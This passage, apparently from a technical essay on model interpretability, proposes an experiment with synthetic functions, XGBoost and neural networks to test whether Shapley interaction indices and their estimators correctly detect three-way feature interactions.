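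If the fit is good, a lender who wants an accurate summary of a model can reasonably stop at pairwise interactions. But a geneticist can't rely on the fit to determine whether a disease requires three particular variants, because a pairwise model may predict almost as well even if all three are required.

### An experiment that would score triples

A decisive test would use functions that a pairwise score can't tell apart. Researchers could start with 12 features, which have 220 triples and only 4,096 coalitions, and generate outcomes from four functions with equal variance:

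- the product x₁x₂x₃
- the sum x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃
- the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- the product x₁x₂x₃x₄

Only the first function has a three-way term and no higher-order terms, provided the features are independent and average zero. The features should take one value more often than the other, so that greedy trees have a useful first split. If their averages are then no longer zero, the products also gain some lower-order terms under marginal removal, so the researchers would calculate the correct values from the true function rather than from the formula as written.

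On each dataset, researchers would train a feedforward network, a pretrained network and XGBoost at depths of 2, 3 and 6, with realistic noise and many random seeds. For every model, they would compute third-order SII, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap exactly, using marginal removal and the same background rows, and rank the 220 feature triples by their average absolute value. XGBoost at depth 2 would serve as a control, because it can't represent a three-way interaction on the scale where its trees are summed.

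The most informative comparison would be between the index value of the true triple in the first function and the largest value of any false triple in the second. If the false triple's value is often as large, no threshold can separate the two, even if the index always ranks a true triple first when there is one. The fourth function would show how often an index reports four triples when the process has a single four-way interaction.

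The researchers could then repeat the test with 30 and 100 features and budgets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 evaluations. Exact algorithms would still compute the correct index values for the tree models, so any further loss in the ranking would come from SHAP-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ or ProxySHAP. Running each estimator once on all triples and once on only those that pass a pairwise screen would show whether screening misses any true interactions.
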